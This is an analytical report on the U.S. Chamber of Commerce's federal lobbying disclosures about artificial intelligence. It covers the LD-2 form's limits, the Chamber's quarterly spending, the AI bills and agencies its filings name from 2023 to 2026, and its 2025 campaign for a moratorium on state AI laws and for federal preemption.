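# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's federal lobbying disclosures on artificial intelligence

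## What the disclosure form requires and what the Chamber reports spending

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the largest business lobby in the United States. It was founded in 1912 and is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for business associations, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*. Its members include small businesses, start-ups, and local chambers of commerce, but the Center for Public Integrity has pointed out that it does not disclose a full list.

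The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires organizations that employ lobbyists to register and to report on their federal lobbying every quarter. They file these reports, on a form called the LD-2, with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who put them in a public database. The reports are the obvious place to start when looking for what the Chamber has lobbied on in artificial intelligence (AI), but they are rather imprecise, mostly because of the form's design.

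### One total, many subjects

The cover page of an LD-2 has one dollar figure. A lobbying firm enters its income from a client, while an organization that lobbies for itself, like the Chamber, enters its expenses. The figure is an estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, and it covers every subject lobbied on that quarter.

After the cover page, the form has a page for each general subject, identified by a three-letter code such as AVI for aviation or BAN for banking, but there is no code for AI. On each page the filer describes the "specific lobbying issues" in free text, usually bill numbers followed by broader phrases such as "various issues relating to." Below that, the filer lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies it contacted, the people who lobbied on that subject, and any foreign entity with an interest in it. The filer also marks which lobbyists are new and lists the government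 jobs they used to hold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's third-quarter report for 2024, for example, lists Rodney Davis as a new lobbyist who was a member of Congress from Illinois from 2013 to 2023.

The page on copyright, patents and trademarks in the Chamber's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of that year lists AI and intellectual property alongside drug price controls, counterfeit imports, pirated streaming and patent fees. The page also lists both houses of Congress, twelve other federal offices and agencies, and 33 lobbyists, but it does not show which of them were involved in lobbying on AI. The first five names, beginning with the Chamber's chief executive, Suzanne Clark, recur on many other pages of the report, including those on aerospace and banking. A lobbyist's name on a page that mentions AI is therefore weak evidence that the person spent much time on AI.

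The form has no line for spending by subject. The filer also does not have to state which side it took on a bill, which official it met, how often, or when. The Chamber sometimes indicates its position anyway, as on the same copyright page, which includes "opposition to Patent Fine Proposal from Department of Commerce". But most bill entries give only a number and a title, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the Chamber supported or opposed the bill.

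The Chamber's filings do not include a figure for AI spending, so any estimate has to rest on an assumption about how to divide the total. Some websites estimate spending by issue. Congress.wiki, which builds profiles of lobbying clients from the filings, divides each filing's amount evenly among its issues. That may be reasonable for a small contract with a firm that works on two subjects, but it would be almost meaningless for the Chamber. The data site Legis1 counts 33 issue areas in the Chamber's 2025 disclosures, so an even split of a $14 million quarter would assign a little over $400,000 to each. Railroads, which took up two entries in the Chamber's report for the fourth quarter of 2023, would get as much as health care, where the entries can run to dozens.

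### What counts as an expense

Even the single total needs some care, because Line 14 of the form offers three methods of calculating it. Method A uses the LDA's own definition of lobbying. Method B uses a definition from the part of the tax code that governs reporting by charities. Method C uses amounts reported under section 162(e) of the tax code, which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. The Chamber chose Method C in its reports for the second quarter of 2022, the fourth quarter of 2023, and the second and third quarters of 2024.

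Method C is practical for an association because it can use the same records for its tax and lobbying reports. It has to calculate the tax figure anyway, since its members cannot deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying.

The two definitions overlap a good deal. Both take in meetings with members of Congress and their staff about legislation, and the preparation behind those meetings. They part at the edges:

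| Activity | Method A (LDA definition) | Method C (section 162(e)) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying Congress on a federal bill | Counts | Counts |
| Lobbying a state legislature | Does not count | Counts |
| Advertising that urges the public to support or oppose a bill | Does not count | Counts |
| Spending to influence an election | Does not count | Counts |
| Lobbying a cabinet secretary on a regulation | Counts | Counts |
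| Lobbying a Federal Trade Commission member on a regulation | Counts | Generally does not count |

The last row follows from how each law defines a senior official. The LDA covers many political appointees across the executive branch. Section 162(e) covers the president and vice president, White House staff, cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies, and a few others near the top. Trying to influence a regulation by talking to a lower-level appointee usually falls outside the tax definition, even though the same conversation would count under Method A.

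If the Chamber fought an AI bill in a state capital, or bought advertisements about one in Congress, the cost would belong in its "federal" lobbying total. The issue pages cover only federal lobbying, so they would not show the state work. The total could also leave out some work on AI rules at the agencies. The additions probably outweigh the omissions, since advertising costs more than meetings, but the filings offer no way to check.

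ProPublica, which runs its own lobbying database, cautions that some organizations report spending they should not, such as the cost of lobbying state governments. Filers using Method C, however, are supposed to include that cost. The Chamber's total is therefore not directly comparable with that of a company using Method A, and a gap between them may partly reflect state campaigns and advertising.

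### The quarterly figures

The table below covers eight quarters. Three of the amounts, including the one for the second quarter of 2024, come directly from the Chamber's filings in the Senate database. Most of the rest come from Legis1, which extracts them from the same filings. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from an analysis in The Fulcrum by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

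| Quarter | Reported expenses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $19.08 million | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Q2 2024 | $13.93 million | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Q3 2024 | $14.75 million | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Q4 2024 | $22.41 million | Legis1 |
| Q1 2025 | $19.34 million | Legis1 |
| Q2 2025 | $19.8 million | The Fulcrum |
| Q3 2025 | $13.65 million | Legis1 |
| Q4 2025 | about $18 million | Estimate from Legis1's annual data |

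The second-hand figures are a little less reliable than the official ones. OpenSecrets provides some support for Legis1's figure for the first quarter of 2025. It put second-quarter spending $10,000 above the first, which implies about $19.79 million for the first quarter, within half a million dollars of Legis1's figure. The $22.41 million figure for late 2024 has no similar check.

The last row is an inference. Legis1 puts the Chamber's spending for 2025 at $71.2 million, and subtracting the other three quarters leaves about $18.4 million. Legis1 also shows a 31.1 percent rise on the previous quarter. If that compares the fourth quarter with the third, the fourth-quarter figure would be about $17.9 million. The two estimates are close enough to support a rounded figure, though the annual total may include some money that outside firms or affiliates reported.

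The filings don't explain why the totals swing so much, but elections may be one reason. The tax definition includes election spending and public advertising, which can raise the total without any more meetings on Capitol Hill. Roll Call's *Chamber of Commerce Spends Over $4 Million a Month on Lobbying* (2013) recorded $29.51 million for the last quarter of 2012, which included a general election, and between $10 million and $14 million in each of the next three quarters. The high figure for the last quarter of 2024, which also included a general election, fits this explanation.

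Neither the last quarter of 2023 nor the first half of 2025 fits this pattern. In the first half of 2025, Congress was working on a large budget and tax bill, and OpenSecrets found that the federal budget was the most heavily lobbied subject in Washington in the second quarter. The Chamber very probably lobbied on it too, but that is a guess about where the money went. There is even less basis for attributing any of the peaks to a surge in spending on AI.

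### Annual totals, affiliates and outside firms

OpenSecrets puts the Chamber's 2024 total at $76.38 million, according to Ballotpedia. The Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* gives $76.2 million. Late or amended filings could explain the small difference. The three quarters of 2024 in the table add up to $51.09 million, which leaves about $25.3 million of the OpenSecrets total for the first quarter and any amounts OpenSecrets adds to the Chamber's own reports.

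It does add something. OpenSecrets' *Client Profile* of the Chamber for 2018 shows the parts:

| Filer, 2018 | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $64.09 million |
| Institute for Legal Reform | $29.82 million |
| Center for Capital Markets Competitiveness | $0.59 million |
| Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) | $0.16 million |
| Global intellectual property center | $0.14 million |
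| **Total** | **$94.80 million** |

The Institute for Legal Reform, the Chamber's affiliate for changing the rules on lawsuits, filed separately for years. Roll Call (2014) reported that it spent $6.24 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2014. OpenSecrets includes the Institute's spending in the Chamber's total, and in 2018 it made up nearly a third. That total was therefore $30 million higher than the sum of the Chamber's own four reports, though neither figure was wrong. C_TEC, the Chamber's technology policy arm, accounted for $160,000. That amount doesn't show how much the Chamber as a whole spent on technology, because the Chamber's own reports cover technology too.

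The Institute's separate share seems to have shrunk since. For the first quarter of 2025, OpenSecrets' analysis implies a figure only about $450,000 above Legis1's, a gap too small to include much spending by a large affiliate. The Chamber's report for late 2023 also has a page on torts, which lists the disclosure of who funds lawsuits, an issue the Institute has lobbied on. The Chamber may now report much of the work that the Institute used to report itself. If so, the Chamber's own totals for recent years are not quite comparable with those from 2018 or before.

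Outside firms account for a much smaller share of the Chamber's spending. When the Chamber hires one, the firm files its own report of what the Chamber paid it. The Chamber's reported expenses should already include those fees, so adding the two would count them twice. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* describes this double counting as a general problem in totaling the database's figures.

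Payments to three outside firms equal only roughly half a percent of the Chamber's total for a year. Congress.wiki's profiles show about $200,000 over four filings from Cornerstone Government Affairs, $140,000 over four from Dentons and $60,000 over four from Akin Gump. The Institute for Legal Reform also hires firms, and Legis1 (2026) reports $120,000 for it through Akin Gump in the second quarter of 2026.

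The Chamber's spending looks fairly flat over a longer period. Braseth, in an OpenSecrets newsletter, reported a total of more than $746 million since 2015, or about $75 million a year through 2024. The 2024 total is close to that average and well below the 2018 total. Legis1's figure for 2025, $71.2 million, is slightly lower than the 2024 total, though Legis1 may not consolidate affiliates in the same way. Any work the Chamber did on AI in these years was therefore part of a budget of roughly the usual size.

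The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, checks a random sample of quarterly lobbying reports each year and asks the filers for documents to support what they disclosed. It has regularly found that most can provide them. Because these audits test compliance across all filers, they give some general reason to trust spending totals like the Chamber's, but they don't confirm any particular total.

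## The AI bills and agencies named in 2023 and 2024

Most of the Chamber's AI entries are on two issue pages, telecommunications (TEC) and science and technology (SCI). Neither page listed a numbered AI bill at the start of 2023. By the end of 2024, together they listed 26, counting a House bill and its Senate companion as one. That count includes a few bills that deal with AI without naming it in their titles, so another reader might get a slightly different number.

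### The entries in early 2023

The Chamber signed its first *Lobbying Report* of 2023 on April 20, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Its AI entries were mostly about things the executive branch had already done:

- the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document from October 2022 that set out principles such as protection from discrimination by algorithms;
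- Executive Order 13859, a 2019 order to promote American AI research;
- AI risk management at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had published a voluntary framework for companies that January;
- a draft White House memorandum from January 2020 on how agencies should approach regulating AI.

The Chamber also listed the European Union's AI Act, on both the TEC page and the trade page.

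For Congress, the Chamber listed only "potential legislation", naming facial recognition, the GOOD AI Act (on the data in AI systems that the government buys) and the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Both bills had died with the previous Congress in January 2023, so the Chamber was presumably preparing for their return. The Algorithmic Accountability Act was reintroduced that September, and the Chamber replaced the "potential" entry with the new bill numbers.

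The rest were general phrases. One TEC entry was just "artificial intelligence", and another was "artificial intelligence regulation, standards, research and development". The Chamber dropped the first from the TEC page in the next report but kept the second through the end of 2024. An entry that broad could cover a meeting about almost any AI policy, so readers can learn very little from it about what the Chamber wanted.

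### The numbered bills

The Chamber first listed AI bills by number in the *Lobbying Report* it signed on July 20, 2023, which included eight. It listed 17 in the next report, signed on October 20, and 26 in the report for the last quarter of 2024, signed on January 21, 2025. The table shows the main bills and which of these three reports included them.

| Bill | What it would do | Q2 2023 | Q3 2023 | Q4 2024 |
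|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability Act | Order a study of ways to hold AI systems to account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Remove a legal shield for online companies from claims over generative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent Automated Governance Act | Make agencies tell people when they are dealing with an automated system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Disclosure Act | Require a notice on the output of generative AI | Yes | Yes | No |
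| REAL Political Ads Act | Require a notice on political ads that use AI-generated images or video | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Make companies assess automated systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending | As "potential" | Yes | Yes |
| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates | No | Yes | No |
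| DEEPFAKES Accountability Act | Require labels on deepfakes | No | Yes | No |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Set reporting and testing duties for higher-risk AI systems | No | No | Yes |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the government's AI safety institute a basis in law | No | No | Yes |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Create a similar center at NIST | No | No | Yes |
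| VET AI Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside checks of AI systems | No | No | Yes |
| PREPARED for AI Act | Make agencies assess risks before they buy or use AI | No | No | Yes |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness | No | No | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Criminalize posting intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent, and make platforms remove them | No | No | Yes |
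| ENFORCE Act | Let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems | No | No | Yes |

Ten of the 17 bills listed in the autumn of 2023 were no longer on the two pages by the end of 2024. They included every bill about AI in elections and nearly all the bills on labeling AI-generated content. None had expired, because that Congress ran until January 2025. Most likely, they had stalled and the Chamber saw no reason to keep working on them. The Chamber had not dropped the subject entirely, since the last TEC page of 2024 also lists "draft legislation around deepfakes".

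The share of bills that would have put new duties or liability on companies or other private parties also fell, from about half of the 17 to about six of the 26: the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, the NO FAKES Act, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the ENFORCE Act and the Section 230 bill. Most of the others would fund research and education, have NIST write voluntary guidance, or govern how federal agencies use AI.

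This may reflect what Congress was doing, which is a simpler explanation than the Chamber turning toward friendlier legislation. Ten of the 26 bills are on the SCI page, and the House Science Committee approved most of those ten in September 2024. They include the LIFT AI Act, which covers teaching about AI in schools, and a bill to help small businesses use AI. A lobby that follows Congress closely would list such bills even if it didn't care much about them.

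### Executive actions

Some of the executive-branch entries follow events closely. In the second quarter of 2023, the Chamber listed two new requests for public comment. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications policy, asked about audits and other ways to make AI systems accountable. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked about employers' use of automated tools to monitor and manage workers. By the third quarter, the Chamber had removed both and added another OSTP request, on national priorities for AI.

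Other entries hardly changed. The SCI page still lists the 2020 draft memorandum at the end of 2024, although the White House had issued the final version in November 2020. The TEC page still lists "Feedback to NIST on AI Risk Management" nearly two years after NIST published its framework. The Chamber evidently carries over a good deal of text from one report to the next, so an entry's first appearance is much better evidence of lobbying than its repetition in later reports.

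The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights appears on both the TEC and SCI pages in all three quarters of 2023 described here and again at the end of 2024. The Chamber may have raised it with officials throughout, or it may have lobbied on it only in 2023 and left the entry in later filings.

Executive Order 14110 is a clearer case because it was new. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, ten days after the Chamber signed its third-quarter report. The order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government, and it gave dozens of tasks to federal agencies. The Chamber listed the order on the TEC page of its report for the last quarter of 2024. By then it had also added the Commerce Department's AI safety institute, set up at NIST, to the SCI page. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, one day before the Chamber signed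 that report.

### Copyright, insurance and labor

The Chamber also added AI to other pages, though more slowly. The copyright and patent page (CPT) had no AI entry in the first quarter of 2023. In the second quarter the Chamber added potential legislation on AI and intellectual property, and in the third it added "emerging issues" around AI, intellectual property and data protection.

The *Lobbying Report* that the Chamber signed on April 22, 2024, lists two AI bills on its copyright page: the No AI FRAUD Act and a draft of the NO FAKES Act. Both concern AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. By the end of the year, the Chamber had moved the NO FAKES Act to the TEC page and added its bill numbers, and had removed the No AI FRAUD Act from the copyright page.

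The insurance page (INS) had nothing on AI in the first and third quarters of 2023. At the end of 2024 it had one entry, "education related to how the insurance industry uses artificial intelligence and related issues". This entry is unusually informative because it describes what the lobbyists were doing, which was explaining an industry's practices to Congress. By then the small-business page also had a new entry, the bill to help small businesses use AI.

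More surprisingly, the labor page (LBR) has no AI entry in the first or third quarter of 2023 or the last quarter of 2024, although it is one of the longest pages in the filings and AI in hiring was already being debated. The Chamber listed the subject on the TEC page instead, as "algorithmic issues in employment", so someone who read only the labor page would miss it.

A search for the words "artificial intelligence" would miss that entry too, along with the automotive page, where U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) listed, for the last quarter of 2023, draft legislation on deploying automated vehicles. Whether lobbying on self-driving cars counts as AI lobbying depends on the definition, and the count of 26 bills leaves it out.

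### The agencies on those pages

These are the agencies on the pages with AI entries, listed for all of each page's topics:

| Page | Federal agencies and offices | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| TEC, Q1 2023 | Commerce, NIST, NTIA, Bureau of Industry and Security, Federal Trade Commission, Federal Communications Commission, OSTP, Office of Management and Budget, Executive Office of the President, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, General Services Administration, Small Business Administration, National Science Foundation, NASA, Agriculture, Treasury, Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services | By Q4 2024, added the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Patent and Trademark Office and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration; dropped the Bureau of Industry and Security |
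| SCI, Q1 2023 | NIST, White House Office, Energy, Commerce | Added State and Homeland Security in Q2 2023, then NTIA and the National Security Council in Q3 |
| CPT, Q2 2023 | Patent and Trademark Office, Copyright Office, Commerce, Justice, State, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, U.S. Trade Representative, Office of Management and Budget, Executive Office of the President, White House Office | Dropped the Office of Management and Budget in Q3 2023; had added NIST by Q1 2024 |
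| INS, Q4 2024 | None; only the House and Senate | |

The Chamber did not necessarily lobby all 20 agencies in the first row on AI. The TEC page also covers broadband, drones, robocalls, semiconductors and children's privacy, and any of these could be why an agency is listed. The Chamber listed the same 20 agencies in each of the first three quarters of 2023, while the number of AI bills on the page rose from none to 16. The copyright page listed the same 11 agencies in the quarter when its first AI entry appeared as in the quarter before. The Chamber could have started talking to some of these agencies about AI without the lists changing.

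The list does point to one agency that the Chamber very likely contacted about AI, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. The commission was not on the TEC page in 2023 but was at the end of 2024, and the only entry on that page that mentions it is "use of artificial intelligence in CFTC-regulated markets". The form would allow another explanation, however.

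The SCI page is also somewhat better evidence than the TEC page because it is much shorter. By the end of 2024 it was almost entirely about AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and research funding, and several of its AI bills would give work to NIST. It is therefore reasonable to infer from that page that the Chamber contacted NIST about AI, but it is much less certain that the Chamber contacted the State Department about AI.

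The TEC page listed 16 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2023 and 34 in the last quarter of 2024, but many of the added names are also on the insurance, tax and retirement pages. The SCI page listed ten in both quarters. Jordan Crenshaw (who led C_TEC), Matthew Furlow, Thomas Quaadman and Michael Richards are on both pages in both quarters. These four are probably closer to the Chamber's actual AI team than the full TEC list is.

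### What the Chamber said in public

The filings do not include the Chamber's position on these bills. Its main early statement outside the filings came in March 2023, when a commission it had set up, led by former members of Congress John Delaney and Mike Ferguson, published a report calling for risk-based regulation of AI, meaning stricter rules for uses that could do more harm.

The commission's report predates all the numbered bills, and readers can't infer the Chamber's view of them from the report's risk-based principle. The Algorithmic Accountability Act targets decisions with serious effects on people's lives, such as hiring and lending, and the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would impose heavier duties on systems with greater potential impact. Either bill could be called risk-based, but someone who accepts that principle could still object to the paperwork, the definitions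 or the choice of regulator.

In 2023, the Chamber filed requests for government records on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. These requests are consistent with the Blueprint's appearance in the Chamber's lobbying filings and suggest that the Chamber was actually interested in it, at least that year. They also suggest some suspicion, since organizations seldom request records about policies they are happy with, but they don't establish that the Chamber opposed the Blueprint.

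The Chamber set out its AI priorities in a letter in September 2023. In the same quarter, it added the CREATE AI Act and most of the deepfake and election bills to its filings. Its public and private work on AI were therefore growing at the same time. But the letter lists general priorities, so it is weak evidence about any one of the 17 bills.

Of the bills in the Chamber's disclosures, the CREATE AI Act most clearly matches a public position. The Chamber had listed it since the third quarter of 2023, and in September 2024 it sent a letter backing the act and several other AI bills. The letter shows that the Chamber was lobbying for the act, a detail the disclosures leave out. This support is expected, because the act would fund shared research facilities and put no new duties on businesses.

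We found no Chamber statement from 2023 or 2024 on the AI Disclosure Act, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act or the ENFORCE Act. The Chamber may well have opposed all three, but it could also have been seeking amendments, or just tracking a bill while talking to the sponsor's staff about something else.

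## The 2025 filings and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Chamber campaigned for this moratorium and, after it failed, kept pushing for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Many entries in the Chamber's lobbying filings are vague, but the filings do mention both subjects. They don't give the Chamber's position on either one.

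### The first-quarter report

The Chamber signed its first *Lobbying Report* of 2025 on April 21. AI appears on at least five issue pages, including telecommunications, science and technology, copyright, insurance and trade. Self-driving vehicles appear on two more, automotive and transportation, where the Chamber listed draft legislation on deploying them.

The biggest change from the previous quarter was the drop in numbered AI bills. The TEC and SCI pages listed 26 between them at the end of 2024 and now listed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The unpassed bills had died with the old Congress in January and sponsors need time to reintroduce them, so the drop doesn't mean the Chamber had lost interest.

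The Chamber covers this gap with the phrase "potential legislation similar to", followed by the number of an old bill. On the TEC page it used the phrase for the CREATE AI Act and the NO FAKES Act. The phrase roughly means that the Chamber lobbied on the idea behind a bill that was not then before Congress. It might have asked the sponsor to reintroduce the bill, to revise it first, or to drop it.

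The phrase "potential legislation similar to" doesn't always refer to a bill that has just expired. The Chamber also used it on the same page for the Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018, and on the copyright page for the Inflation Reduction Act, which had been law since 2022.

Old items probably stay on the list because removing them takes effort. The report runs to dozens of pages, and it is easier to edit last quarter's text than to write a new report. A filer also risks more by leaving out something it lobbied on than by listing something it didn't.

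Some entries in the Chamber's reports were out of date. President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, so the Chamber could have lobbied on it only during the first three weeks of that quarter. But the Chamber still listed the order in the *Lobbying Report* it signed on July 20, 2026, a year and a half after the revocation. The Chamber also listed the CREATE AI Act inconsistently. By late 2025, it had put the act's new bill number on the TEC page, but the SCI page of the same report still listed the act as "potential legislation" under its old numbers.

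The new entries are more useful. They list Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025 to replace Biden's approach to AI; the Chamber's own "response to request for information" on the AI Action Plan that the order called for; and the nomination of Michael Kratsios to lead OSTP, the White House science office. The Action Plan entry is unusually concrete because it refers to a document the Chamber sent to the government.

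The Chamber's copyright page lists potential legislation on AI and intellectual property, along with guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions. Its trade page lists the European Union's AI Act and "international artificial intelligence policy". The trade page also names 54 lobbyists, most of whom presumably worked on tariffs that quarter.

The TEC page lists 33 lobbyists and 18 agencies, and the SCI page ten lobbyists and six agencies. Five agencies that were on the TEC page in early 2023 are missing from this filing, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination. The page still lists "algorithmic issues in employment". Either the Chamber had stopped raising the subject with that agency, or the entry was left over from an earlier filing.

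The group of lobbyists most likely to work on AI also changed during the year. Jordan Crenshaw, Matthew Furlow, Thomas Quaadman and Michael Richards were still on both pages in the first quarter. By the fourth quarter, Furlow and Quaadman were no longer on either page, and Michael Blanco had joined Crenshaw and Richards on both.

### How the moratorium entered the filings

The House had not yet taken up the moratorium in the first quarter, and it does not appear on the TEC or SCI page of that quarter's report. A keyword search of the report would still produce two false hits. The "H.R. 1" on the energy page is the Lower Energy Costs Act, an unrelated bill from the previous Congress that had the same number. The "preemption" on the transportation page is about state laws on meal and rest breaks.

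H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, was a budget and tax package that the House passed by 215 votes to 214, according to Law360's *Loophole To Budget Bill's AI Rule May Complicate Tech Regs*. Its AI provision barred states and localities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", with some exceptions. In June the Senate Commerce Committee released a version that, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) explained, replaced the direct ban with a condition on federal funding. States would have had to choose between regulating AI and receiving broadband money. Congress dropped the provision before Trump signed the bill on July 4.

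By the third quarter the Chamber had added H.R. 1 to its TEC page. On its own, that entry would be poor evidence of AI lobbying, because the Chamber wanted the bill to pass with or without a moratorium. The Chamber also listed the bill under tax, energy, health and small business, and Legis1 quotes its description of an 18-month campaign for the bill, which was about preventing a tax increase.

But the Chamber also added a much clearer entry to the page, on the proposed "10-year moratorium on enforcement of state and local AI-specific regulations". Legis1's summary of the third-quarter report leaves out this entry, which is the best evidence in the filing, and mentions only H.R. 1 under telecommunications.

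The timing is odd because the moratorium had failed, at least in that bill, four days into the quarter. The entry may have been left over from the spring, or the Chamber may have been among those trying to revive the idea. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* cites a Politico report from that September in which Senator Ted Cruz said the moratorium would return.

The fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report*, signed on January 20, 2026, makes the second explanation more likely. The Chamber kept the moratorium entry and added a new one, "preemption of state-level regulations on artificial intelligence". The new entry is very unlikely to be left over from the spring, and its wording is clear. The Chamber also listed the annual defense authorization bill on the TEC page. House Republican leaders had considered attaching AI preemption to that bill in late 2025, so the listing could be another sign of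 the campaign, but it could equally concern drones or some other part of a very long bill.

In the report for the second quarter of 2026, the Chamber kept both entries and added "potential legislation to create a federal framework" for governing AI. It also shortened the page considerably, removing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an old entry about feedback on AI risk management. It still listed Biden's revoked order, so the entries that remained were not necessarily current.

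The Chamber added several other AI entries to the TEC page in the second half of 2025:

- the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies seek temporary waivers from federal rules to test AI products;
- the Chip Security Act, on keeping track of exported AI chips;
- the AI for Main Street Act and the AI-WISE Act, both meant to help small businesses use AI;
- an Education Department proposal to give priority to AI in its grants.

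The Education Department first appears on the page's list of agencies at about the same time as the last of these entries, so the Chamber probably contacted the department about AI.

The Chamber did not list data centers on the TEC page in the first, third or fourth quarter of 2025 or the second quarter of 2026. The closest entry is on the energy page for the first quarter of 2025, where the Chamber listed the reliability of the electric grid and "increasing demand growth". Data centers were a major reason electricity demand was growing, so the Chamber may well have discussed them under this heading, though new factories and electric vehicles would fit it too.

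### The Chamber's public campaign

The Chamber said much more outside its filings. In a June 6, 2025 article for C_TEC (Richards, 2025), Richards, one of the lobbyists on the TEC and SCI pages, argued that the moratorium would give Congress time to write national rules and that conflicting state laws hurt small businesses most.

Three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a letter to the Senate's leaders "strongly" supporting the moratorium. More than 180 groups signed it, nearly all of them state and local chambers of commerce, from 44 states. The other national signatories included associations of oil producers, meat companies and wholesalers, but no national technology association. The omission was presumably deliberate, since a senator who is unmoved by a technology company may still listen to a chamber of commerce in their home state.

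The letter's main argument is that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that the resulting patchwork would limit what companies could offer anywhere. Companies prefer to sell one product nationwide, so a strict law in one state could restrict what people can buy in states without one. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on the letter's statistics, which are weaker. For example, the letter cites a Chamber report in which 25 percent of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. Those concerns could include copyright, privacy or contracts, so the figure doesn't measure the burden of state AI laws.

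Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group opposed to the moratorium, warned that it could eliminate a wide range of state protections and put nothing in their place. PYMNTS reported that analysts estimated it could affect as many as 700 current or pending state laws, some of which opponents said had nothing to do with generative AI. The Chamber's letter describes the moratorium as covering "AI-specific" rules, which sounds narrower than the House's wording on automated decision systems.

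The disagreement depends largely on whether Congress would have used the ten years to pass its own rules. The letter says only that Congress could adopt tailored rules "as necessary". People who expect Congress to act soon can see the moratorium as a transition to national rules, while those who don't will see it as ten years with very few rules. Most of the AI bills in the Chamber's earlier filings died in committee or without a final vote, which gives some support to the second view.

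In its annual report for 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that it had "pursued and won House passage" of the moratorium. There is good evidence that the Chamber pursued passage, but it is harder to assess whether it won it. The moratorium was part of an enormous tax and spending package, and few members can have decided how to vote because of the AI provision. The package passed by one vote, so almost any supporter could claim to have made the difference.

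The Chamber was also not alone in the push. Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* attributes it to the large technology companies, and its explanation hardly depends on the Chamber. Both organizations have a reason to favor their own accounts, since the Chamber wants to impress its members and Issue One wants to criticize technology lobbying. The Chamber probably helped, but neither account shows how much.

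The annual report's second claim, which received less attention, is that the Chamber successfully advocated for federal agencies to consider states' AI regulations when awarding funds. This idea became part of Trump's AI Action Plan. Like the Senate's version of the moratorium, it uses federal money to discourage state laws. The claim is plausible because the Chamber's first-quarter filing shows that it responded to the request for ideas for the plan. However, the filing doesn't show whether the Chamber proposed this idea or officials already had it in mind.

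After the moratorium failed, the Chamber sent comments to OSTP in October 2025. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that, among other measures against state AI laws, told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Crenshaw praised the order the same day in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) and asked Congress to make the policy permanent through a federal framework. The Chamber then welcomed the national framework of March 2026. Its filing for the second quarter of 2026 has a new "federal framework" entry that closely matches Crenshaw's request.

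### How much of this is in the filings

The filings show that the Chamber lobbied on the moratorium and on preemption, and that it started listing the moratorium sometime between the spring and autumn of 2025. They don't show that the Chamber favored both. A reader would probably guess this correctly, but only from what they already knew about the Chamber.

Little is missing from the filing's moratorium entry. It describes the moratorium in the same ten words as the Chamber's June letter, almost certainly because someone copied them from one document to the other. The entry lacks only the words "strongly support", which come just before the description in the letter.

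The Chamber did not list the December 2025 order on its TEC or SCI page for that quarter, or on its TEC page for the second quarter of 2026. Oddly, its filings include a revoked Biden order but omit a current Trump order that it publicly praised. The omission could be innocent, since the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't treat a public statement as a lobbying contact, and the new entry on preemption could cover any private conversations about the order.

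The fourth-quarter TEC and SCI pages have no separate entry for the October comments to OSTP. The law exempts comments submitted in response to a public notice, so the Chamber didn't have to list them. But it had listed its response on the Action Plan earlier in the year, so its practice isn't consistent. The Chamber may therefore have responded to requests for comments that don't appear in its filings.

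The federal disclosures also don't cover lobbying in the states, although state laws were the campaign's target. VPAP's *Alex Daniel*, a page from a site that tracks money in Virginia politics, shows that a Chamber employee registered to lobby there in October 2025. "Legislation regulating the use of artificial intelligence" is the last of ten subjects on the registration, after medical malpractice, class actions and "forever chemicals". The registration shows that the Chamber was preparing to lobby on AI bills in at least one state while asking Washington to override such laws, though it isn't evidence of a large state campaign on AI.

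### What changed between 2023 and 2025

This table compares the Chamber's AI entries in the first three quarters of 2023 with those in the fourth quarter of 2025. It covers the TEC and SCI pages, plus the trade page for the EU's AI Act.

| Entry | Change by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | New |
| Preemption of state AI regulations | New |
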